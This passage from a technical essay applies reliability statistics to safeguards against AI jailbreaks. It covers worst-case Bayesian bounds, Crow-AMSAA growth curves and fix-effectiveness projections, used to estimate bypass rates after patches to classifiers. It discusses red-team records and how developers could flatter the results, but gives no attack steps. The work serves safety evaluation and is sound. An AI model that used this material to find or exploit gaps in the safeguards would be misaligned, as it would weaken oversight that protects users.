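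The last row also shows how much the result depends on certainty. Without any old evidence, it takes about 175,000 clean trials to show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 26.3 per million, so the old system's record has saved more than 40% of the testing. With *c* = 0.9, the same 100,000 trials support a worst-case expectation of only 114 per million. The standard calculation would reach that figure with 40,394 trials and no old record, so an assessor with 90% confidence would have done better to ignore the old system than to use it in this way. The savings are rough because Littlewood and colleagues compare an expected value with a confidence bound, but the direction is clear enough.

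### When more old trials call for more new ones

A safety target is usually a bound, and Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) later extended the approach to bounds in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They start by objecting that IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, accepts a record of past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict because small changes can cause a large loss of reliability but rarely do.

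The main example is a self-driving car that has driven many miles in one city without a fatal accident and is about to move to another. The company wants 95% confidence that the rate of fatal accidents is below one per 100 million miles, about the rate for human drivers. It is already 90% confident that the true rate in each city is a hundred times lower than this target. It is also 95% confident that the new city is no more dangerous for the car than the old one. The company would need 75.5 million miles without a fatal accident in the new city if it relied only on its belief about the accident rate.

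If the company has driven few miles in the old city, it needs more than 75.5 million miles in the new one, despite its confidence that the new city is no worse. This requirement falls as the old record grows and is lowest at roughly 460 or 475 million old miles, depending on the exact form of the no-worse claim. Beyond that, every further clean mile in the old city raises the requirement, without limit.

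This happens because the company's stated beliefs don't exclude a world in which the car is nearly perfect in the old city and just bad enough in the new one to miss the target. A very long clean record in the old city fits that world better than most others, so its weight in the worst-case prior keeps growing. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience would hardly support such a belief, but they reply that nothing the company said rules it out. An assessor who finds the result absurd should look for and state further evidence, for example that the chance of a harmful change does not depend on how good the old system was. In their calculations, such claims reduced the effect but did not remove it.

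For safeguards, it is easier to imagine a good old version being followed by a poor patched one. A single deployment mistake, like the one Sharma and colleagues found, can leave an excellent classifier inside a poor safeguard. If the patch introduced such a mistake, half a million failed attacks on the old version would give no evidence of it, yet a power prior would count every one of them in the new version's favor.

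The exact level of confidence in the no-worse claim sometimes makes no difference. In one version of the car example, the company needed as many new miles with 80% confidence in that claim as without the claim, because it was already 90% confident that the car met its engineering goal in each city. But raising confidence in the no-worse claim above 90% reduced the number of new miles needed.

### Records that contain a bypass

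The 2021 results assume that neither system has failed, and Salako and colleagues left failures on the old system to future work. The old version of a patched safeguard has nearly always failed at least once. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to records with failures, but only for a single system. Like the 1997 stopping rules, their method assumes that a repair changes nothing, but it replaces the uniform prior in those rules with a few statements about how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of several ranges.

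To compare the two, they gave each range the same probability that the uniform prior gives it. The target was a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands.

| Failures in the record | Total demands, uniform prior | Total demands, worst case with three ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The boundaries between the ranges here are one failure per million demands and one per 10,000. With no failures, the conservative method needs ten times as many demands as the uniform prior. The uniform prior's shape within each range therefore has a large effect on the result, and an assessor who chose it to represent ignorance may not have meant to assume so much. A first failure adds about 4,600 demands under the uniform prior and about 5,500 under the conservative method, so the increases are similar even though the totals are far apart.

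Failures also make some beliefs useless. Suppose the assessor says only that the failure probability is probably below one in 10,000. In the worst case, all of that belief is in a failure probability of exactly zero. The first failure rules that out, and no number of later successes can restore the belief. To benefit from clean trials after a bypass, a developer has to state a more specific belief, such as a 20% chance that the failure probability is between one in a million and one in 10,000.

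Assessing a patched safeguard requires combining a failure on one version with a claim that the next version is no worse, but the method doesn't do this. The running example worked around the gap by accounting for the bypass in the distribution for version 1 and then applying the 2020 formula to version 2.

Repetitive testing is a separate reason to discount a trial record. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow each test's outcome to depend on the previous one. In the extreme case, the first outcome determines all the others, so a clean run of any length is as likely as a single clean trial, with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that a single trial fails. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. A red team that keeps rewording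 one prompt may come close to this extreme case. The discount for repetition applies to attempts on both versions, so a developer should keep it separate from the discount for the patch.

### What would support the claim for a safeguard?

In 2020, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified a no-worse claim. For ordinary bug fixes, they suggest that *c* = 0.5 would be conservative, because programmers intend to improve the software and succeed more often than they make it worse. That value is probably too low to be useful here. In the running example, it gives a worst-case expected rate of 0.105%, well above the 0.067% from a restart, so the developer needs better evidence for the no-worse claim than the programmers' intentions.

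The design of the patch can provide some confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues consider a system to which engineers add an independent safety monitor that can only trigger the safe action. The old system would also have failed on every demand where the new one fails, so the failure probability can't rise, whatever it was before. A developer could likewise leave the old safeguard untouched and add a filter that can only block. The new version would then still stop any fixed attempt that the old one stopped. Engineers may connect the filter wrongly or slow the system down enough to disable something else, but confidence well above 90% seems reasonable.

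The same argument applies to lowering a classifier's threshold. Many classifiers score each exchange and block everything above a threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold and changes nothing else, the classifier blocks everything it blocked before and some more. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, because it can raise some prompts' scores and lower others. A retrained classifier may have a much lower bypass rate overall and still admit some attacks that the old one stopped.

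For retrained classifiers, the developer's patch history is a better guide. Salako and colleagues would limit confidence in a fix according to how often similar fixes, approved through a similar process, have reduced reliability. If a developer has measured the effect of eight earlier patches and none did harm, a uniform prior gives 90% confidence that the ninth will not. Reaching 95% takes 18 harmless patches, and 99% takes 98. Each measurement has to compare the old and new versions on the same attacks, for instance by replaying past attacks or using held-out variants, and has to cover more than the technique that prompted the patch.

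A better score for one component is limited evidence that the whole system has improved. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a new component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the system less reliable if the specification is wrong. For example, a new classifier could do better on a labelled set of harmful prompts but make the safeguard less reliable if the labels miss a kind of harm that only the old classifier happened to catch.

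Retuning is the most predictable threat to the claim. Patches often make a safeguard refuse more harmless requests, as the new classifier for Claude Fable 5 did with coding requests, and users complain. If the developer responds by raising the blocking threshold, the threshold argument applies in reverse. The retuned version lets through everything its predecessor did and more, so it can't be safer and may well be less safe. A developer who ships the patch and the looser threshold together can't tell from the design whether the safeguard is now more or less safe, and has to measure the combined effect. Changing the underlying model at the same time raises the same problem, because the old attempts tested the safeguard with a different model behind it.

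Doubt also accumulates over a series of releases. If a developer is 90% confident that version 2 is no worse than version 1, and 90% confident that version 3 is no worse than version 2, their confidence that version 3 is no worse than version 1 is only guaranteed to be at least 80%. In the running example, the attempts on version 1 stop being useful at about that level of confidence. A developer who patches weekly and wants to keep using a record for ten patches at 90% confidence overall would need about 99% confidence in each patch.

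## Can a growth curve be fitted to the discovery of bypasses?

A no-worse claim covers one patch at a time, but a developer with a long patch history could look at the whole sequence. If the patches work, bypasses should become rarer as testing goes on, and a growth curve fitted to that decline may give an estimate of the current bypass rate.

### Duane's straight line

In the early 1960s the engineer J. T. Duane plotted failure records from generators, hydro-mechanical devices and jet engines that their makers were testing and repairing. For each product he divided the number of failures so far by the test time so far, which gives the cumulative failure rate. When he plotted that rate against test time, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell close to a straight line. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for weapons programmes, gives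 the line as

$$\ln\frac{N(t)}{t} = \ln\lambda - \alpha \ln t$$

where *N*(*t*) is the number of failures by time *t*, λ sets the overall level and α is the steepness of the fall. Taking exponentials and multiplying by *t* gives

$$N(t) = \lambda t^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = 1-\alpha$$

A straight line on these scales means that every doubling of test time lowers the cumulative rate by the same percentage. If α is 0.5, the rate falls by 29% between hour 100 and hour 200, and by another 29% between hour 10,000 and hour 20,000, so improvement slows as testing continues. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of Pentagon practice by a panel of the US National Academies, gives the usual explanation, which is that failure modes with high rates tend to show up first, and repairing one of them removes more risk than repairing a rare one.

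### Crow's statistical model

Duane's line doesn't account for chance, so it can't show whether an apparent improvement is more than luck. In 1974 Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, extended it to do so, and the result is now called the Crow-AMSAA model. In his model, the expected number of failures by time $t$ is $\lambda t^\beta$, and the actual number varies around it according to a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. Between times $t_1$ and $t_2$ the expected number is $\lambda(t_2^\beta - t_1^\beta)$, and the count in one interval does not affect the count in the next.

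The current failure rate is the slope of the expected count:

$$\rho(t) = \lambda\beta t^{\beta-1}$$

The current failure rate equals β times the average rate since testing began. The rate is falling if β is below 1 and rising if β is above 1. If β is 1, the rate is constant, as it would be if the repairs did nothing.

For a safeguard, *t* counts attempts instead of hours. *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a reference work by the reliability software maker ReliaSoft, allows this for single-use items that either work or fail, provided that failures are rare and there are many trials.

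To fit the curve, suppose the red team stops after a number of attempts *T* that it fixed beforehand, having found *n* bypasses at attempts $t_1, \dots, t_n$. The logarithm of the likelihood of that record is

$$n\ln\lambda + n\ln\beta + (\beta-1)\sum \ln t_i - \lambda T^\beta$$

The best-fitting parameters make this as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives $\lambda = n/T^\beta$, so the curve passes through the observed total at the end of the test. Doing the same for β, and substituting that value of λ, gives

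$$\hat\beta = \frac{n}{\sum \ln (T/t_i)}$$

Bypasses found early in the test add a lot to the sum and so lower β, while those found near the end add almost nothing and so raise it.

### Five bypasses in 20,000 attempts

The running example had only one bypass, which is too few to fit a curve. Suppose instead that a red team makes 20,000 attempts on a safeguard and finds five bypasses, each of which the developer patches immediately.

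| Bypass at attempt | *T*/*t* | ln(*T*/*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50.0 | 3.912 |
| 1,300 | 15.4 | 2.733 |
| 3,500 | 5.71 | 1.743 |
| 8,000 | 2.50 | 0.916 |
| 15,000 | 1.33 | 0.288 |

The logarithms add up to 9.592, so β is 5/9.592, or about 0.52. The average rate over the whole test is 5/20,000, or 2.5 bypasses per 10,000 attempts. Multiplying by β gives a current rate of about 1.3 per 10,000.

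That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only five events. Wheeler's *Reliability Growth Modeling Analysis of the Space Shuttle Main Engines* (1990) gives confidence intervals for this model. After five failures, the 90% confidence interval for the true average gap between failures is 0.352 to 4.517 times the estimated gap. The estimated gap here is about 7,700 attempts, so the interval is 2,700 to 34,700 attempts. As a rate, that is 0.29 to 3.7 bypasses per 10,000 attempts, a 13-fold range.

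The interval leaves a 5% chance of error at each end, so 3.7 per 10,000 is also an upper bound at 95% confidence and can be compared with the bounds from restarting and pooling.

| Rule | Evidence used | Upper bound per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting | No bypass in the last 5,000 attempts | 6.0 |
| Pooling | Five bypasses in 20,000 attempts | 5.3 |
| Growth curve | When each of the five bypasses came | 3.7 |

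A method in the Department of Defense handbook for combining test records converts a growth record into a roughly equivalent record for a system that never changed. It halves the number of failures and divides the test time by 2β. The five-bypass record becomes 2.5 bypasses in about 19,200 attempts on the current version. The curve's gain thus comes from keeping nearly all the old attempts while removing half the bypasses, which is a milder form of the deletion that made useless patches look effective. However, the conversion lowers the estimated bypass rate only because β is below 1. If β had been 1, the result would have been 2.5 bypasses in 10,000 attempts, which leaves the average rate unchanged but makes it less certain.

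The curve's advantage over restarting also disappears if the red team keeps testing and finds no more bypasses. By about attempt 29,000, which is 14,000 attempts after the last patch, both methods give a bound of roughly 2.1 per 10,000. After that, restarting gives the tighter bound, and it needs no assumption about how the earlier patches worked.

### Did the patches help at all?

Five bypasses are barely enough to show whether reliability grew. The 90% interval for β runs from 0.21 to 0.95, but the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 1.07. The wider interval includes 1, the value for a constant bypass rate, so it is consistent with the patches having had no effect. If the rate had been constant, five bypasses would cluster this heavily near the start of the test about 4% of the time.

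(Anyone repeating this calculation should be careful with the formula in ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA Confidence Bounds*. The raw estimate of β tends to be too high, and analysts correct it by multiplying by (*n* − 1)/*n*, which here gives 0.42. The formula works for the corrected value. Applied to the raw 0.52, it would give a 90% interval of 0.26 to 1.19.)

More bypasses would narrow the interval for the current rate, but only slowly. Wheeler's figures, turned from gaps into rates, give these 90% ranges:

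| Bypasses found | True current rate as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 to 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.22 to 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.39 to 2.1 |
| 30 | 0.61 to 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.78 to 1.3 |

Engineers developed the method for products that fail often. Wheeler applied it to five sets of shuttle engine records with between 24 and 56 failures each, and an example in the handbook is an aircraft that failed 49 times in its first 100 flight hours. A safeguard with that many bypasses would give a fairly precise curve, although estimating the rate would not be its developer's most urgent task.

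The model can't fit a curve to a record with no bypasses, because the formula for β becomes zero divided by zero. This is true whether the record contains 100 attempts or a million. The model therefore can't estimate a rate of universal jailbreaks for the Anthropic safeguard that went through 198,000 attempts without one. An analyst could fit a curve to the narrower bypasses that testers did find, but it would describe only bypasses of that kind.

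One bypass is hardly enough to fit a curve. For the running example, with its single bypass on attempt 3,000 of 4,500, the formula gives a β of 2.5, which implies that the safeguard is rapidly getting worse. The usual correction multiplies this by zero, which implies that the current rate is zero. When failures are too few to check the fit, the Department of Defense handbook's fallback is to pool all the trials. It calls the result conservative on the assumption that the latest version is at least as reliable as each earlier one, so the analyst must again defend a no-worse claim.

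### Smooth curves and sudden changes

A safeguard changes only when somebody patches it, so its true bypass rate should move in steps, but Crow's curve falls continuously. In the example, the fitted rate drops from 1.5 to 1.3 per 10,000 between attempts 15,000 and 20,000, although nobody patched the safeguard then. The National Research Council panel counts this mismatch among the model's theoretical problems. It matters little when there are many small patches, because a smooth curve then stays close to the steps.

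A large jump in reliability is a more serious problem, and the handbook warns that the model will not fit if repairs cause such jumps. Suppose the five bypasses come at attempts 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000, after which the developer redesigns the safeguard and the remaining 18,000 attempts all fail. The fitted curve spreads this one improvement over the whole test and gives an upper bound of 2.4 bypasses per 10,000 attempts. Restarting the analysis after the redesign gives 1.7. The curve's bound is weaker because it mixes evidence about the new version with evidence about a much worse one.

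Analysts can check the fit with the Cramér-von Mises test, which measures how far the failures lie from where the curve would put them. According to ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a record of five failures fails the test at the 5% level if its score exceeds 0.199. The redesigned safeguard scores about 0.26, so the test would detect the poor fit at the 5% level but not at the more lenient 1% level, where the limit is 0.30. The original five-bypass record scores 0.027 and passes easily.

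Passing a goodness-of-fit test is weak evidence for a growth model when failures are few, and a model can pass even when a larger record visibly departs from its curve. The aircraft in the handbook had 16 failures in its second 20 flight hours, where the curve predicted 10, and five in the next 20, where it predicted nearly nine. The model still passed the handbook's test for grouped data.

The test also cannot detect a step up in the bypass rate that has not yet led to a bypass. If the fifth patch had introduced a weakness that raised the true rate to 5 per 10,000, there would still be about an 8% chance that the last 5,000 attempts all failed. The record would then be the same as the one in the example and would give the same bound of 3.7 per 10,000, which is below the true rate. The curve assumes that the latest patch continued the trend of the earlier ones, and the attempts since that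 patch are the only direct evidence that it did. Restarting uses only those attempts, so its bound of 6.0 per 10,000 does not depend on that assumption.

### Where the count starts

In Crow's model, an extra early failure can lower the estimated current failure rate, which matters for anyone with a stake in the result. If the red team had found a sixth bypass at attempt 40, the safeguard's record would be worse, yet the estimated current rate would fall from 1.3 to 1.1 per 10,000 and the upper bound from 3.7 to 3.0. This happens because an early failure makes the improvement since then look steeper, and the model extends that trend to the end of the test.

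Littlewood and Wright's stopping rules work the opposite way, counting every failure against the system and giving no credit for repairs. The growth curve gives more credit the worse the system was at the start, so a developer could exploit it by beginning the count with a crude prototype that testers break within minutes. The Department of Defense handbook comes close to addressing this problem in its version of the model for separate trials. It says the assessment should include the analyst's reasons for choosing where to start the count and how to group the trials, because the result depends on those choices.

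The handbook also restricts the model to a single test phase, as does ReliaSoft. Testing conditions should stay the same within a phase, so that the repairs are the only change. The National Research Council panel gives the example of a system that engineers first test in the cold, where they find and repair several faults. If they then test it in the heat, its reliability may appear to fall, even though it has fewer faults than before.

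For a safeguard, the equivalent of a new test phase would be a move from in-house testers to a public bounty, or from chemistry questions to cyberattacks. A change in the attackers' effort or skill would have the same effect, even if nobody announced a new phase. If the developer starts a new curve for each phase, the earlier data are no longer used, just as with a restart. If the developer fits one curve to all the phases, β measures changes in testing as well as the effect of the patches. For example, testers who lost interest would find fewer bypasses even if the patches had no effect.

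The model suits a developer who patches during the test, because later attempts then show how well the patches worked. If the developer applies all the patches after the test, the record contains no evidence of their effect, and the analyst needs a separate projection based on how much risk each patch removes.

### What software models assume about each repair

Crow's curve describes the total effect of many repairs and requires no assumption about any single repair. From the 1970s onwards, software researchers built models that include assumptions about individual repairs, and four of these models became standard.

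The Jelinski-Moranda model starts with a fixed, unknown number of faults, each of which causes failures at the same rate. Every repair removes one fault completely and adds none, so the failure rate drops by an equal amount each time and eventually reaches zero. The Goel-Okumoto model also assumes perfect repairs and a finite number of faults, but it treats that number as random and lets the expected failure rate decay exponentially with testing. In the Musa-Okumoto model, the expected failure rate falls by a constant percentage with each failure found, so early repairs reduce it more than late ones, and there is no limit on the total number of failures. In the Littlewood-Verrall model, a repair usually lowers the failure rate but can also raise it, which the other three models don't allow. After each repair, the model draws a new failure rate at random from a distribution that normally shifts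 towards lower rates as repairs accumulate.

These assumptions have large effects when the data are sparse. The table shows the best estimates of the current rate from four models fitted to the same five bypasses in 20,000 attempts.

| Model | Current rate per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Crow-AMSAA | 1.3 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 0.8 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 0.4 |
| Jelinski-Moranda | 0 |

Under the Jelinski-Moranda model, the most likely total number of weaknesses is five, which would mean the developer has removed them all. Few people who work on safeguards would believe that, but it can't be ruled out from the record. This model fits the five bypasses slightly better than the other three models do, but the differences in fit are too small to choose between the four.

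Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, accept that no single model is accurate in all circumstances and that nobody can tell in advance which will suit a particular program. They recommend applying several models to the program's own failure data and checking which has predicted later failures well. They say this often produces accurate predictions when there are enough failures. With only five bypasses, an analyst might use the first three to predict the fourth and the first four to predict the fifth, but two predictions are too few to judge a model's accuracy.

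### Growth curves and very low failure rates

Even when a growth model fits well, reliability improves more slowly as a system gets better. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with a military command and control system that had 130 failures in testing. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while total test time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Making the system 3.6 times as reliable therefore took nearly 12 times as much testing. Their figures imply a β in Crow's model between 0.52 and 0.55 at every stage, similar to the five-bypass example.

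Like the American panel, they explain this by the order in which faults appear, with the rarest coming last. They cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. In their view, better models would not solve the problem, because the information comes from failures and a very reliable system produces hardly any. They conclude that growth modelling can support only fairly modest reliability claims.

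Suppose the developer of the five-bypass safeguard wants to reduce the bypass rate from 1.3 to 0.1 per 10,000 attempts, and the same curve continues to hold. The red team would have to reach about 4.3 million attempts, by which point it would have found about 80 bypasses and the developer would have patched every one. A zero-failure test of the same target takes only 300,000 attempts, but a safeguard would need a rate well below the target to have a good chance of passing.

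The curve may also not hold for that long. A power law with β below 1 falls towards zero for as long as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini report evidence that the reliability of some large systems instead levels off after a long series of repairs, because each repair becomes as likely to make the software worse as better. A developer who extrapolated from the early patches would then overestimate how much later patches would help.

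The National Research Council panel, which studied weapons programmes, reached a similar view of extrapolation. It considered growth models reasonable for planning how much testing a new system will need when little else is known, and suggested taking β from similar systems that had already been tested. It also accepted them for tracking current reliability, if the analyst checks the assumptions. But it suspected that in many programmes the models were only fitting curves to data, and doubted that they did this better than ordinary regression. It did not support using them for forecasting without a comprehensive validation, which it expected would show that they regularly fail beyond the very near future.

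The panel had two general objections, both of which apply to safeguards. The first is that the amount of testing is often a poor predictor of reliability, since more attempts improve reliability only if they lead to good patches. The second is that the models usually leave out the circumstances of the test. These objections call for care in tracking, which here means estimating the bypass rate of the version the red team has just tested. Once the developer patches that version, estimating the new version's rate before anyone has attacked it is already forecasting.

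Littlewood and Strigini object to that forecast because most growth models either assume perfect repairs or average the bad ones into a long-term trend. An average is little help to someone who has to rely on one particular version, which may be the one with the bad repair. The only way they saw to become confident that a repair had introduced no new fault was to run the repaired system for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

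## How much risk does a patch remove?

When the developer applies patches only after the last attempt, an analyst can estimate the new version's bypass rate by judging, for each weakness, how much of the risk its patch removes. Weapons engineers have worked this way for decades. Hall (2008), in *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems*, reviews such methods back to 1964, all of which count a repair as removing only part of a weakness's risk.

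### The fix effectiveness factor

The fix effectiveness factor, *d*, is the fraction of a failure mode's rate that a repair removes. If a weakness lets through 2 attempts in 10,000 and its patch has a *d* of 0.7, the weakness will let through 0.6 in 10,000 afterwards. According to the Department of Defense handbook, a repair rarely eliminates a failure mode completely.

The handbook sorts failure modes by what engineers do about them. They leave A-modes alone, repair BC-modes during the test, and repair BD-modes after it. A safeguard developer might leave a weakness alone because a patch would block too many harmless requests, and the weakness's failure rate would then stay the same. The analyst has to assume a value of *d* only for patches made after the test. According to the handbook, these delayed repairs are likely to be less effective, because there is no further testing to show engineers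 that a repair failed or introduced a new fault.

For past Army programmes the handbook gives a mean *d* of 0.70 and a range of 0.55 to 0.85. These are averages over all the repairs to a system, so single repairs presumably vary more. The handbook credits the figures to a 1990 study by Ellner and Trapnell but does not describe their method. It notes that software fixes may have higher factors. ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended* also calls 0.7 an empirical average, but cites no study and suggests 0.4 or less for a cautious analysis. Engineers often choose *d* by judgement. ReliaWiki recommends testing the repair before choosing a value, and warns that the true factor is lower if the repair creates new failure modes.

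The value of *d* also depends on how broadly the analyst defines the weakness. Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so *d* is about 0.99 if the weakness is that technique alone. If the weakness includes every related technique, *d* could be much lower. The narrow definition doesn't reduce the risk, because the related techniques then count as separate, undiscovered weaknesses.

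Some repairs look better in testing than they will in use. The Department of Defense handbook mentions temporary fixes that differ from those in the final product and testers who stop using a device because they know it is faulty. Until the test ends, avoiding the device has the same effect as a repair with a *d* of 1. A red team would make the same mistake if it dropped a family of attacks because the developer had promised to deal with those attacks later.

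### Crow's projection

Larry Crow, who developed the Crow-AMSAA growth curve, also devised a projection for repairs made after the test. It estimates the new failure rate as

$$\rho = \lambda_A + \sum_i (1-d_i)\,\lambda_i + \bar d\,h$$

Here $\lambda_A$ is the combined rate of the modes that engineers leave alone, $\lambda_i$ is the rate of repaired mode *i* before its repair, and $\bar d$ is the average fix effectiveness factor. The symbol *h* is the rate at which new modes are still appearing when the test ends. It is also the combined rate of all undiscovered modes, because any failure from one of them would reveal a new mode.

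The five bypasses from the growth-curve example came at attempts 400, 1,300, 3,500, 8,000 and 15,000, in a test of 20,000 attempts. Suppose that each came from a different weakness, and that the developer patches all five at the end of the test, each with a *d* of 0.7. The first term is zero because no weakness is left unpatched. Each weakness caused one bypass in 20,000 attempts, or 0.5 per 10,000, and its patch leaves 30% of that, or 0.15. The total for all five is 0.75 per 10,000.

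For the last term, the analyst fits the Crow-AMSAA curve to the times when testers first found each weakness. The corrected β is 0.417, so *h* is 5 × 0.417/20,000, or 1.04 per 10,000. Multiplying *h* by 0.7 gives a last term of 0.73 per 10,000. This brings the projected rate to about 1.5 per 10,000, down from 2.5 before the patches. Without the last term, which accounts for undiscovered weaknesses, the estimate would be half as large, at 0.75 per 10,000.

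It may seem odd to multiply *h* by 0.7, since nobody has patched the undiscovered weaknesses. The ReliaWiki derivation explains why. The second term attributes the whole observed rate of 2.5 to the five known weaknesses, but if undiscovered ones account for 1.04, the known ones account for only 1.46. Patching reduces that 1.46 to 0.44 and leaves the 1.04 untouched, which again gives 1.48. In symbols, with $\lambda_B$ for the combined rate of all the repairable modes, found or not, and the same *d* for every repair,

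$$(1-d)(\lambda_B-h)+h=(1-d)\lambda_B+d\,h$$

About 70% of the remaining risk therefore comes from weaknesses that nobody has found. Better patches cannot reduce this part. Raising *d* from 0.55 to 0.85, the range in the Army's past programmes, only lowers the projection from 1.7 to 1.3, and perfect patches would still leave 1.04.

More testing would find more weaknesses, but imperfect patches limit how much that helps. Engineers call the limit the growth potential, which is the reliability they would reach if they found every repairable failure mode and repaired it as effectively as before. In the example, this corresponds to a rate of 0.75 per 10,000. Reaching 0.1 per 10,000 would require an average *d* of 0.96, unless the developer patched some weaknesses more than once.

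Crow later extended the projection to tests in which engineers make some repairs immediately and delay others. The extended model starts with the current failure rate from the growth curve, subtracts the rate of the delayed modes, and adds the part of that rate that will remain after their repairs, plus the new-mode term for delayed modes. In the Department of Defense handbook's example, a system with 56 failures in 400 hours has a current rate of 0.130 failures per hour and a projected rate of 0.092 after the delayed repairs.

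With few failures, the estimates may be inconsistent. Suppose the developer had patched the weaknesses found at attempts 400 and 8,000 immediately and delayed the other three. The growth curve gives a current rate of 1.3 per 10,000 for the whole safeguard, but the three delayed weaknesses alone have an estimated rate of 1.5. The extended model then projects a rate of 0.7, which is too low to believe. The handbook warns of problems when the estimated rate for the parts exceeds the total.

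It also warns against choosing which repairs to delay based on when the failure modes were discovered. If engineers repair early discoveries at once and leave later ones until the end of the test, the delayed modes will all have late discovery times, and the estimate of how many remain undiscovered will be wrong. A safeguard developer could easily make this mistake by patching freely at first and then freezing the code before a release.

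### Evidence from repeated bypasses

In the five-bypass record, no weakness caused a second bypass, even though all five stayed in place until the end. If those five accounted for most of the risk, some of them should have caused another. This suggests that the safeguard has many weaknesses, that the red team has found only a few of them, and that patching those few would leave much of the risk in place.

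Hall developed projections for systems such as missiles, which either work or fail on each trial. The version in the Department of Defense handbook uses the number of failures from each mode and ignores when they came. It treats the modes' failure probabilities as draws from a Beta distribution, and reduces the observed frequency of each known mode by a shrinkage factor θ, because modes that have shown up tend to look more common than they are. The model assigns the rest of the observed failure rate to undiscovered modes. When failures are rare and the number of modes is large and unknown, the projected rate is approximately

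$$\theta\sum_i(1-d_i)\frac{N_i}{T}+(1-\theta)\frac{N}{T}$$

where $N_i$ is the number of failures from mode *i*, *N* is the total, and *T* is the number of trials. In the simpler of the handbook's two estimation methods, θ is approximately

$$\theta \approx 1-\frac{\sum N_i}{\sum N_i^2}$$

The handbook requires at least one mode to have failed more than once, because the parameters of the Beta distribution cannot otherwise be estimated. If five weaknesses have one bypass each, for example, both sums in the formula for θ equal 5, so θ is zero. The projected rate is then 2.5 per 10,000, the same as before the patches, whatever value of *d* the analyst chooses.

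If the first weakness had caused a second bypass, the safeguard would have let through six attempts, or 3.0 per 10,000, and θ would be 0.25. Patches with a *d* of 0.7 would reduce the projected rate to about 2.5, a fall of less than a fifth. If a single weakness had caused six of ten bypasses and four others had caused one each, θ would be 0.75 and the patches would remove just over half of the risk.

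Crow's projection gives 1.5 for the original record because it also uses the discovery times, which cluster near the start. But the projection assumes that each weakness causes bypasses at a constant rate until the test ends. Under that assumption, a weakness that caused exactly one bypass was equally likely to cause it at any point in the test, so the timing doesn't help estimate how common the weakness is, and the early clustering is luck. If it wasn't luck, something changed during the test, perhaps the testers' effort, and the rates weren't constant.

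ReliaWiki recommends checking this assumption by testing whether the confidence interval for β, fitted to all the failures, includes 1. For the five bypasses, the 95% interval includes 1 but the 90% interval doesn't. With β set to 1, Crow's new-mode term rises from 0.73 to 1.75 and his projection also becomes 2.5. The case that these patches reduced risk at all therefore depends on the spacing of five events, so 2.5 is the safer estimate.

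To get better evidence, a developer could leave known weaknesses unpatched, preferably in a test copy of the safeguard, while the red team continues. The testers would have to choose attacks without regard to what had already worked, because deliberately repeating a successful attack would show that the technique is reliable, but not how often a fresh attempt would find it.

### Deleting or discounting a repaired failure

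Deleting a repaired bypass from the record sets the second term of Crow's projection to zero, as if *d* were 1. It also drops the third term, as if no undiscovered weaknesses remained. Together, these assumptions reduce the estimated rate in the example to zero.

| Treatment of the five bypasses | Estimated rate after the patches, per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Delete all five | 0 |
| Count each as 0.3 of a bypass | 0.75 |
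| Crow's projection, *d* = 1 | 1.04 |
| Crow's projection, *d* = 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Hall's model, no repeated bypasses | 2.5 |

The second row uses the method that the Department of Defense handbook calls the adjustment procedure, which counts each repaired failure as 1 − *d* of a failure. The handbook describes it as widely used and presents Crow's projection as an attempt to replace it. The procedure is too optimistic because it takes the growth potential as the current failure rate, in effect assuming that engineers have already found and repaired every mode.

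A simulated example in the handbook shows the size of the error. The system had 100 repairable failure modes with a combined rate of 0.1 failures per hour, and other modes that added 0.02. It failed 42 times in 400 hours, and 32 of those failures came from 16 of the repairable modes. With repairs that averaged a *d* of about 0.7, the adjustment procedure gives a rate of 0.045 per hour and Crow's projection gives 0.066. Based on the simulation's true rates, finding all 100 modes and repairing each with a *d* of 0.7 would leave about 0.05 per hour. The adjustment procedure therefore gives a lower rate after 16 repairs than the rate expected after all 100. Deleting the 32 failures altogether would give 0.025, half of that expected rate.

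The handbook lists "no purging" of data among the benefits of Crow's growth curve, which keeps every failure in the record.

Discounting can also decide whether a safeguard meets its target. In the earlier example with one bypass in 4,500 attempts, counting the bypass as 0.3 of a bypass lowers the 95% bound from 0.105% to about 0.079%, so the developer meets the target of 0.1%. But a record with a single bypass provides no evidence for the discount.

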